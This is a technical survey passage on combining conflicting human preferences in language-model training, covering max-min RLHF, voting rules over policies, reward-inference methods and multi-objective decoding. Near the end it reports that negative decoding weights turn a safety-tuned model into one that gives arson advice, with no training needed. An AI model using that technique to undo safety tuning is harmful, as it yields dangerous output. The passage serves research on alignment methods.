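The last step mistakenly squares the distance between the parameters without squaring ε(1 − η(u)), so the formula is stronger than the proof justifies. The assumption about the data is also strong, because with three or more responses an average of Bradley–Terry models is usually not a Bradley–Terry model. Even so, if the pooled model's choice probabilities differ from a group's own, the two rewards have different optimal policies and that group has a positive gap.

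### What the theorem proves

The theorem measures each group's gap from its own best policy. The KL penalty gives each group exactly one best policy, so if two groups' best policies differ, every policy leaves a gap for at least one of them. This includes the max-min policy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

Suppose A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and β = 0.5. Group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons.

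| Policy | Probability of A | Gap for group 1 | Gap for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's best policy | 0.88 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Trained on the pooled reward | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Max-min training reduces the minority's gap by increasing the majority's. The population's average gap rises from 0.13 to 0.22. This trade-off may be fair, but the theorem does not justify it, because it does not compare the two methods. If the groups were the same size, training on the pooled reward would produce exactly the max-min policy.

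In this example, adding the two groups' rewards with equal weights also gives the max-min policy. More generally, with a KL penalty, some fixed weighting of the groups' rewards has the max-min policy as its only optimum, just as some fixed weight solves a constrained problem. The fault is therefore that each group's share of the data determines its influence, and the theorem does not show that using a single reward is itself a problem.

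### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

MaxMin-RLHF first fits a separate reward model to each group, inferring which users belong together if the groups are unknown. It then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest.
2. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, with a KL penalty.

The algorithm's first step compares Bradley–Terry scores from different groups' models. The zero points of these scores are arbitrary, so adding 5 to every score from one group's model can stop the algorithm from ever selecting that group. The published algorithm has no step that aligns the scales.

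Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this test resembles the three-response problem with a good compromise. The results show that pooling can miss such a compromise, but they provide little evidence about groups whose wishes conflict.

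The larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated users from pairs of groups. When the groups were equally large, the pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. In the 10:1 row, the first group is larger.

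| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / detailed | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Compared with the 10:1 model, max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the reward models for max-min training came from an even split of users, so the 1:1 row is a fairer comparison. Against that row, the advantage was 8 points for the expert group and less than 3 points elsewhere, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts.

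The results for friendly and unfriendly answers also suggest that the groups' preferences conflicted less than the labels imply. If the groups wanted exactly opposite things, their win rates would add up to 100%, but under max-min training they add up to 113%. GPT-4 was probably also rewarding qualities that both groups liked.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing utilities between people by using only each person's ranking of policies. Ordinary voting rules require a finite list of candidates, but there are infinitely many policies, so the method uses volumes in the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for person i is the fraction of the polytope's volume that i likes no better than that policy. This equals the probability that i likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. Doubling a person's reward or adding a constant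 to it doesn't change the rank.

For the three responses, the polytope is a triangle of probabilities. When c = 0.4, the coin flip between A and B ranks at 58% for both people, and "always C" ranks at 40%. When c = 0.8, the coin flip ranks at 31% and "always C" at 80%. The coin flip therefore ranks higher in the first case and "always C" in the second, and finding this does not require comparing the two people's rewards.

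Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules from voting theory to these ranks.

**Proportional veto core.** Any x% of the people can veto x% of the policies. With two people, each can block a policy if they prefer more than half of all policies to it. With c = 0.4, each prefers 60% of policies to "always C" and can block it, but neither can block the coin flip. To find a policy that nobody can block, the algorithm goes through the n people in turn and removes the remaining policies that each person likes least, taking out 1/n of the original volume each time. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total return.

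**Quantile fairness.** A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for everyone. A policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37%, always exists, regardless of the number of people or their preferences. The proof uses the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. Any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side (Grünbaum's theorem), so at least that fraction of policies is no better than the centroid for each person. The centroid doesn't depend on people's preferences, so much better policies may exist. The max-quantile rule searches for the largest possible q, checking each candidate value with a linear program.

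**Approval and Borda.** Under α-approval, a person approves a policy whose rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of ranks.

Approval voting is easy to compute when α is at most 1/e, because there is a policy that everyone approves, but it is NP-hard when α is above 7/8. At α = 1, people approve only their favourite policies, and even a rough approximation is hard. The proof uses the known hard problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a network with no links between them. Each node becomes a person, and each link becomes a state where the policy must side with one of the two people it connects. Two linked people can never both get their favourite policy, so finding the policy with the most approvals means finding the largest set of unlinked nodes. The complexity of the Borda rule is open. Alamdari and colleagues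 use integer programming to compute these rules in practice.

They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time while the others may deteriorate. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and the size of their penalties varies. The table gives Nash welfare and the Gini index, where 0 means complete equality. Both use each person's returns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

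| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rank-based rules produced much more equal results. But the utilitarian and max-min rules were sensitive to the size of people's penalties, and the comparison includes no version of them that rescales returns first. The experiment therefore shows the harm from incomparable units more clearly than any advantage of voting over simple rescaling.

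Volume also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the designer adds a fourth response that is identical to B. With c = 0.4, the coin flip between A and B still earns both people 0.5, but its rank rises from 58% to 79% for person 1 and falls to 31% for person 2, because more of the polytope now favours person 2. The max-quantile rule would move toward B, even though the achievable returns have not changed.

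The warehouse problem had 243 states and six actions, and every rule finished in under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of people, states and actions will need better algorithms. A language model has far more states than that, because each partial text is a state.

### Projection optimisation

Non-linear welfare functions also take a lot of compute to optimize for language models. Xiong and Singh object that the earlier approach of training directly on the combined reward requires retraining the policy whenever the welfare function changes. They replace the non-linear problem with a series of weighted-sum problems.

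The designer first defines a target set, which contains every list of returns whose power mean is at least some level. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find the point in the target set closest to the average returns so far.
2. Use the direction toward that point as the weights for the next round.
3. Find the best policy for the weighted sum and add its returns to the average.

Suppose c = 0.4 and the target is at least 0.5 for each person, ignoring the KL penalty. With equal weights, A and B tie, and the first round might choose A, which earns (1, 0). The closest target point is (1, 0.5), so the next round puts all the weight on person 2 and chooses B. Averaging the two rounds gives a fair coin flip between A and B, which earns (0.5, 0.5) and meets the target.

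The theoretical version returns an average of the policies from every round. The practical version averages the weights and combines models that each specialise in one objective. It does this by raising each model's probabilities to a power and multiplying the results. Once the specialists are trained, the designer can change the welfare function without further training.

Xiong and Singh tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with seven rounds, pairing harmlessness with helpfulness or humour. With p = 0.5, their method came closest to the target in nine of ten settings, ahead of two methods based on weighted sums and one trained directly on the non-linear reward. Results against MaxMin-RLHF were mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF, but for harmlessness and humour it was 1.097 with theirs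 and 1.146 with MaxMin-RLHF.

The method can also serve several groups that value the same objectives differently. It can aim for the region where all the groups' target sets overlap, or minimise a combined measure of each group's distance from its own target. In tests of the first option with two simulated groups, it came closer to the overlap than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. Someone still has to set each group's target, and a more demanding target will shift the policy further toward that group's preferences.

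### Voting and max-min training in 2026

Nash learning from human feedback (unrelated to Nash welfare, though both are named after John Nash) trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, instead of giving each response a single score. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any other policy. This works even when majority preferences form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If all three margins are equal, the resulting policy gives each answer a third of the time.

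Halpern and colleagues bound the worst-case ratio of the best possible total welfare to the welfare this method achieves, assuming that each person makes one comparison and that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If η here measures how consistently people choose, the ratio grows like η/2 under Nash learning, and no other method can do better. With a pooled reward model and no KL penalty, it grows at least as fast as η. Consistent choices make the problem harder because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. For example, if both people always pick the response they prefer, their choices split evenly on every pair among A, B and C, whether c is 0.4 or 0.8.

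In a summarisation experiment in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained with Nash learning beat one trained with standard RLHF 59.8% of the time. However, Nash learning follows the majority. If 80% of people prefer A to B and these are the only options, it always chooses A when there is no KL penalty. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the welfare guarantee covers the whole population but not its subgroups, and looks for a single policy that satisfies a similar guarantee for many overlapping groups. A separate policy for each group would work if the groups did not overlap, but a person who belongs to several groups can receive only one policy.

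Recent work on max-min training has mostly applied it to objectives instead of people. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) samples eight replies at each turn of a conversation, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 1 for practical progress and for emotional quality. Training then ranks the replies by the lower of their two scores and favours the top reply over the bottom one. The average lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64 in emotional-support conversations and from 0.58 to 0.66 in price negotiations. The same judge chose the training examples and graded the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. *RVPO* (2026) applies a softened minimum to the separate rewards when it computes the advantage.

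Taking the minimum is easier to justify here because one judge scores both objectives on the same scale. With people, the first difficulty is getting the right data. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses ranks higher under a more egalitarian welfare function, because pooled votes can hide conflicting preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to infer the mix of preferences in the population, and a designer can then optimise any welfare function.

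*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting systems to each user instead of searching for a better aggregation rule. Personalisation removes the need for one compromise policy, but it can still serve some users badly. In the experiments in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), each user had their own policy, yet most baseline methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction.

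## Conflicting rewards as evidence about one goal

Giving each user a separate policy does not help when the conflicting rewards describe the same user. In the earlier example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. The designer has to use two rewards, at least one of which is wrong, to infer what she wants.

### Multiplying likelihoods

Let θ be the reward that describes what Alice really wants, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the rewards that two methods inferred. If the methods make independent errors, Bayes' rule gives

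p(θ | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ) · p(θ₁ | θ) · p(θ₂ | θ).

The last two factors are likelihoods. Each is the probability that a method would infer the reward it did if θ were true. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer toast or cake, and each method identifies her favourite 80% of the time. If both methods point to toast, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for toast and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for cake, so the probability of toast rises to 94%. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if the methods make errors independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the second method adds no information and the correct probability is 80%.

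Multiplying the methods' probabilities goes wrong when a method is less reliable than its error model assumes. For example, the method based on Alice's words might give about 99% to toast, 1% to no preference and 0.001% to cake, while the method based on her choices gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying and rescaling then gives 83% to no preference, though each method gave it only about 1%.

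The combined distribution can also be far too narrow. One baseline that Krasheninnikov and colleagues test assumes that each inferred weight equals the true one plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, combining two inferred weights gives a distribution centred on their average with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation is the same whether the weights are 4.9 and 5.1 or 0 and 10, even though a gap of 10 would almost never occur if the assumed noise level were right.

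A better model of human error would fix this, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt anyone can get such a model exactly right. So they look for a rule that produces a broader distribution over rewards when the sources conflict.

### What the broader distribution should contain

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as the number of cakes, and that the agent can learn more about the reward while it acts. They want the distribution to have four properties:

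- **Independent errors:** each weight may be wrong in one input and right in the other, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from either input. For inputs (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), this adds (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).
- **Intermediate trade-offs:** the distribution should include rewards that trade the features off at rates between those of the two inputs.
- **Informativeness:** if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately. If a robot would use soap under both inputs, it should not have to ask about soap.
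- **Balance:** the behaviours that the two inputs produce should be about equally probable.

Their example of intermediate trade-offs is an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options are a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 and a 1-hour flight for $9. One input reward sets the value of an hour at $9, which makes the fastest flight best, while the other sets it at $0.11, which makes the cheapest flight best. But the $2 flight is best if an hour is worth between $0.25 and $1.33, and the $6 flight is best if it is worth between $1.33 and $3. An assistant that considers only the two input rewards would never ask Alice about either of these flights.

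Independent errors and informativeness trade off against each other. A designer who puts more trust in what the two inputs agree on has less protection if both are wrong about it.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. It draws one reward from the combined distribution as follows:

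1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of episodes. In each one, the agent pursues θ₁ with probability b and θ₂ otherwise. The agent is noisily rational, meaning that it nearly always takes an action that is much better but chooses almost at random between similar ones.
3. Apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to the whole set. This finds a single reward under which the same kind of agent would produce the same average features.

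Repeating these steps gives a sample of rewards. Each one leads to average features that lie on the line between those from the two input rewards, so MIRD satisfies the strong version of informativeness. Because the true return is linear in the features, an agent with the same noisy planning that follows any sampled reward earns at least as much true return as it would under the worse of the two input rewards.

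This construction can discard a good compromise. In the three-response problem with c = 0.8, if each response has its own feature, a nearly rational agent picks A under one input and B under the other, so C hardly ever appears in the simulated episodes and the inferred rewards never rank it first. But if exactly one source is right and each is equally likely to be, C is worth 0.8, while A and B are worth only 0.5 on average. Adding the two rewards would select C. Krasheninnikov and colleagues distrust such compromises because they can lose something both inputs' behaviours have in common. In their example, both behaviours lead to states with a certain feature, but the average of the two rewards leads to a state without it.

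A variant called MIRD-IF protects against independent errors. In step 2, it draws rewards from all combinations of the inputs' weights, instead of just θ₁ and θ₂. If the inputs differ on 20 features, there are more than a million combinations.

The five baselines work directly with the weights. "Additive" uses a single weighted sum of the inputs, and "Gaussian" uses the noise model described above. "Line between inputs" draws random weighted averages of θ₁ and θ₂. "All averages" does the same with every combination of their weights, and "uniform points" draws the combinations themselves with equal probability. The table shows which properties each method has, including the strongest version of informativeness it satisfies. The medium version applies only if the inputs agree on all features, and the weak version only if every combination of their weights also leads to the same behaviour.

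| Method | Independent errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Line between inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| All averages | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

### Acting under the broader distribution

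The breadth of the distribution over the weights affects what an agent does only if the agent can learn more before it commits itself. Otherwise, because expected reward is linear in the weights, the agent acts as if the average reward were certainly true, and it gains nothing by randomising.

Suppose an agent has one jar of flour. It can make pasta directly, or it can make dough and then turn the dough into cake or toast. No step can be undone. One input reward gives 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other gives 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Under the average reward, cake and toast are worth 1.5 each, so the agent makes one of them immediately. If the inputs are equally likely to be right and the agent can ask Alice which one is right without reducing the reward, it does better to make dough, ask her, and then make the food worth 3.

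The best plan changes again if both of the 3s might be wrong. If all four combinations of the cake and toast weights are equally likely, making dough before asking earns 2.25 on average, because the dough is useless if Alice wants neither cake nor toast. Asking while the agent still has the flour earns 2.5 on average.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered the existing algorithms for this kind of planning too expensive, so they tested only whether the agent keeps its options open. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

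Q(s,a) − λ · E[ max(Q_r(s, do nothing) − Q_r(s,a), 0) ],

where Q is the expected return and Q_r is the return achievable under a sampled reward r. The penalty applies to actions that make some plausible reward harder to achieve.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the agent in a small simulated kitchen with the same recipes. With the rewards from the example, the agent kept the flour under the four methods that allow for independent errors. It made dough under MIRD and the line between inputs, and went straight to making cake or toast under the additive method. The experiment does not show which behaviour is best, because that depends on how the inputs are likely to be wrong. The researchers count keeping the flour as a success if the weights fail independently, and making dough as a success if the inputs correctly indicate that Alice wants cake or toast.

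In another test, both inputs favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. Every method except the Gaussian made the cake. The Gaussian did not because its average weight was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake. A third test gave toast a weight of 1 in one input and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the larger weight determine the agent's choice, although their agents sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward for dough was negative.

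These results come from a single toy environment with five random seeds. MIRD needs known transition probabilities and a list of all the states, and every sampled reward requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Why pairwise comparisons can hide a mixture

MIRD starts with two separate rewards. A designer may instead have one pool of comparisons and suspect that several reward functions produced them. This can happen even when all the comparisons come from one person. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Separating the pool would identify the candidate rewards, though not which one is right.

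Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that it is sometimes impossible to recover a population's differing preferences if each person makes only one anonymous comparison, however many people answer. Suppose half the people score responses by a weighted sum of features, and the other half use the same weights with opposite signs. If the first group prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(z), the second does so with probability σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The average is 50% for every pair and every choice of weights, the same as in a population with no preferences.

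Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish opposing preferences from no preference, even when every pairwise comparison splits evenly. Suppose half of them score a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Each pair splits evenly, but in a three-way choice the short and long answers get about 44% each and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody had a preference, each would get a third. Someone who picks the medium answer prefers it to both of the others, and separate comparisons by different people cannot show how often that happens.

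Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights if rewards are linear in known features, there are infinitely many people, and the features of the responses vary enough.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for a different model, in which people's scores for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Because the scores can be correlated, one of a person's choices can be used to predict what else they will like. For three responses, the model has four unknowns after fixing the zero point and scale, but pairwise data give only three probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that infinitely many versions of the model fit any such data, while only one fits data on which of the three responses people choose as best.

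Pairwise data can sometimes identify the types in a mixed population, however. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study populations with exactly two types of people, each following a Bradley–Terry model. With five items, there are nine unknowns (four relative scores per type and the size of one group) and ten pairwise probabilities. They prove that with at least five items, the probabilities determine the two types except in a set of cases with measure zero, which randomly chosen scores and group sizes would almost never fall in.

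The two equal groups with opposite preferences are one of those exceptions, and also one of the conflicts a designer would most want to detect. The proof assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly. In practice, populations close to an exception are also hard to tell apart, because different explanations predict almost the same probabilities.

### Learning from rankings

A ranking shows several preferences that come from the same person. Myers and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. They show that rankings of K items can identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! types, again apart from exceptional cases. Six items are enough to identify two types, and eight items are enough for six types. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) adds that exceptions exist when there are at least (K + 1)/2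 types, which means five or more for eight items.

In simulations, pairs of artificial experts ranked six trajectories at a time. A model with two reward functions became more accurate over 15 rankings, while a model with one did not improve. Myers and colleagues also tested the method with 24 people, who were told either to land a simulated spacecraft softly or to keep it in the air. The algorithm was not given these instructions. In the spacecraft task, when the algorithm chose the most informative questions, it needed only 9 or 10 rankings to match the performance it reached after 15 rankings with random questions. In another study, 26 participants, working in pairs, ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves.

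The designer has to specify the number of reward functions in advance. Ranking many items also takes time, so choosing the best of three is probably more realistic for long chatbot answers.

### Linking answers from the same person

Another way to recover the missing information is to keep pairwise comparisons but record which ones came from the same person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with a latent variable z, a list of numbers that summarises a user's preferences. One network, the encoder, reads several of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over z. Another predicts the reward r(s,z) of state s for that user. Training maximises

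E[ log P(the user's choices | z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) ),

where the expectation is over q. The first term rewards accurate predictions under the Bradley–Terry model, and the second keeps q close to a fixed prior p(z). The policy also takes z as an input, so a new user only has to answer a few questions.

The scale of the learned rewards varied greatly between users, which made it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing each state's raw reward with a value between 0 and 1, the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data.

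One test of Variational Preference Learning (VPL) used a maze where simulated users wanted the agent to go to different goals. A single reward model averaged the users' rewards, and the policy trained on it went to a goal that none of them wanted. With VPL, the agent inferred each user's goal and did about as well as one that was told the goal. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number of answers the agent needed.

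The language-model experiments measured how often the reward model predicted a simulated user's choice. The pets data contain only comparisons on which two users disagree, and the other rows use types of users who value different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), an earlier method, predicts a range of rewards for each response but cannot distinguish between users.

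| Data and model | Single reward | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two user types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four user types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Two user types, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all user types agreed, so a model that cannot tell users apart could beat guessing only by following the majority. The data were not evenly balanced between users, so the single reward and DPL could score well above 50% on the pets data. VPL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree more often.

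Designers cannot learn the average reward across types of users from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even a little information about annotators helps, and that feedback from every type of user lets designers learn the best single policy for the average reward.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for an even split between two answers. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may consider the answers equal but have to pick one. Asking the same people twice identifies a firm split, because people with firm views repeat their answer. Letting people abstain shows when they consider the answers equal.

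If people measure the same thing with random error, averaging more answers will reduce that error. But if they firmly disagree about one goal, some of them are consistently wrong, and more answers of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how they are split.

In simulations with 512 ordinary comparisons per question and up to 64 of each additional kind, only combining repeats with abstentions reliably distinguished the cases. For a single question with the simulated levels of disagreement, the theoretical guarantee at 95% confidence would require about 9,000 repeated pairs. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable views, so it would overestimate firm disagreement if people remembered and repeated their first answer.

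## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

The KL penalty in language-model training keeps the policy close to the reference policy and gives the optimal policy an exact formula. With this formula, a designer can train one policy per reward and multiply the policies' probabilities to get the best policy for any weighted sum of the rewards.

### The Gibbs target

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y. Training maximises

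J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where the average is over the responses of π. The Gibbs target is the distribution

p(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals p. The Gibbs target p is therefore the only optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β KL(π‖p).

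Adding a constant to the reward changes Z but not p, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't matter. The reward's scale does matter, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(p(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so we can compute the reward, up to that constant, from a fully trained policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this relation to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

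### The geometric mixture

Suppose πᵢ is the Gibbs target for reward rᵢ, and every source has the same reference policy and the same β. Raise each πᵢ to the power wᵢ and multiply:

Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ = π₀(y)^(w₁ + … + w_K) · exp( Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β ) / Π Zᵢ^wᵢ.

If the weights sum to 1, the first factor is π₀(y). The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The result is the Gibbs target for the reward Σ wᵢrᵢ, so the geometric mixture of the single-reward optima is the optimum for the weighted sum.

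The table applies this to the three-response problem with c = 0.8, β = 0.25, a uniform reference and equal weights.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for source 1 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Optimum for source 2 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Before rounding, the product of the two probabilities of A is 0.681 × 0.0125, and its square root is 0.092. B has the same value, and C has 0.306. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.491, gives the last row. Training on the average reward gives the same probabilities. The average reward is 0.5 for A and B and 0.8 for C, so the probabilities are proportional to e², e² and e^3.2.

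The mixture gives C most often, though neither specialist does, because C is the only response that is fairly likely under both. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them would give C a probability of 0.31.

The mixture is optimal for the penalised objective, but this does not guarantee that it is Pareto-optimal for the rewards. With c = 0.4, it gives C a quarter of the time and each source's expected reward is 0.47, whereas a coin flip between A and B would give each source 0.5. The mixture still includes C because dropping it would increase the KL penalty.

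Each condition in the proof matters. If the specialist for source 2 was trained with β = 0.125 instead of 0.25, the equal-weight mixture becomes (0.04, 0.30, 0.66). This is the optimum for a weighted sum that counts source 2 twice as much as source 1, even though the designer weighted them equally. A source also gets too much weight if its reward model has a wide spread of scores. If the weights sum to more than 1, the reference probabilities count more than once, and the designer has to divide out the excess.

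Real specialists are only approximately optimal. Suppose that, for every response, each specialist's log-probability is within L of the right value. The mixture's log-probabilities are then within 2L, so by the formula for the loss, the mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 2βL. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of this kind in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The guarantee is weaker for long responses because errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens.

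### Combining models while they write

Shi and colleagues use the identity to combine finished models during text generation. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), repeats three steps:

1. Each model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. MOD adds the logarithms of these probabilities, weighted by wᵢ.
3. It appends the token with the highest total and returns to step 1. A more thorough version keeps several promising partial responses.

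A user can change the weights between requests without any training, but every model has to run at once. The models must share a tokenizer but can differ in size.

Tests with Llama 2 7B compared MOD with rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters, and with retraining on the weighted sum of the rewards. For summaries judged on quality and faithfulness, MOD generally reached better trade-offs than both. For a chat assistant, it beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, and by 12.8% in overall reward when three objectives had equal weight. Retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

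MOD looks for a highly probable response instead of sampling one, so it does not reproduce the optimal policy's probabilities. It would always give C in the example. Shi and colleagues note that they therefore could not measure its KL divergence from the reference, and that higher rewards alone do not fully justify the method.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. Higher scores are better, except for toxicity.

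| Weights (coding, safety, general) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

The last mixture beats the coding model on all four measures. But with equal weights, the coding score is lower than any single model's. The identity does not strictly cover this case, because the models differ in size and the coding model had only supervised training. Shi and colleagues assume that supervised training implicitly maximises some reward.

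Weights can also be negative as long as they sum to 1, and a negative weight reverses the objective it applies to. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who can read a safety-tuned model's token probabilities could therefore use it to build a harmful model without any training.

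Others have had less success combining token probabilities. *EMORL* (2025) reports a fluency score of only 0.1575 for this approach and attributes it to merging disconnected predictions. It found that combining the models' internal representations worked better.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains the specialists from the start to be combined. Its method, PRISM, uses one network with a different learned prefix for each reward. Another prefix learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward, and PRISM subtracts that prefix's log-probabilities from the mixture. The combined policy generates the training responses and serves as the next reference policy.

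One experiment compared PRISM with GRPO and GDPO on science questions. The overall score averages the percentages of answers that were correctly formatted, accurate, and both. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.73 and the best alternative scored 44.96. Much of that gap came from formatting. On the harder benchmark, PRISM formatted 81% of answers correctly and GDPO 26%, while their accuracy was 33% and 28%. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led by 0.6 points. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the published lead is 8.0 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it is wrong. Recalculating from the component scores gives a lead of 2.6 points.

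### Whole responses and single tokens

The identity holds for the probabilities of whole responses. MOD and PRISM multiply the probabilities of single tokens and rescale at every step, which generally gives a different distribution.

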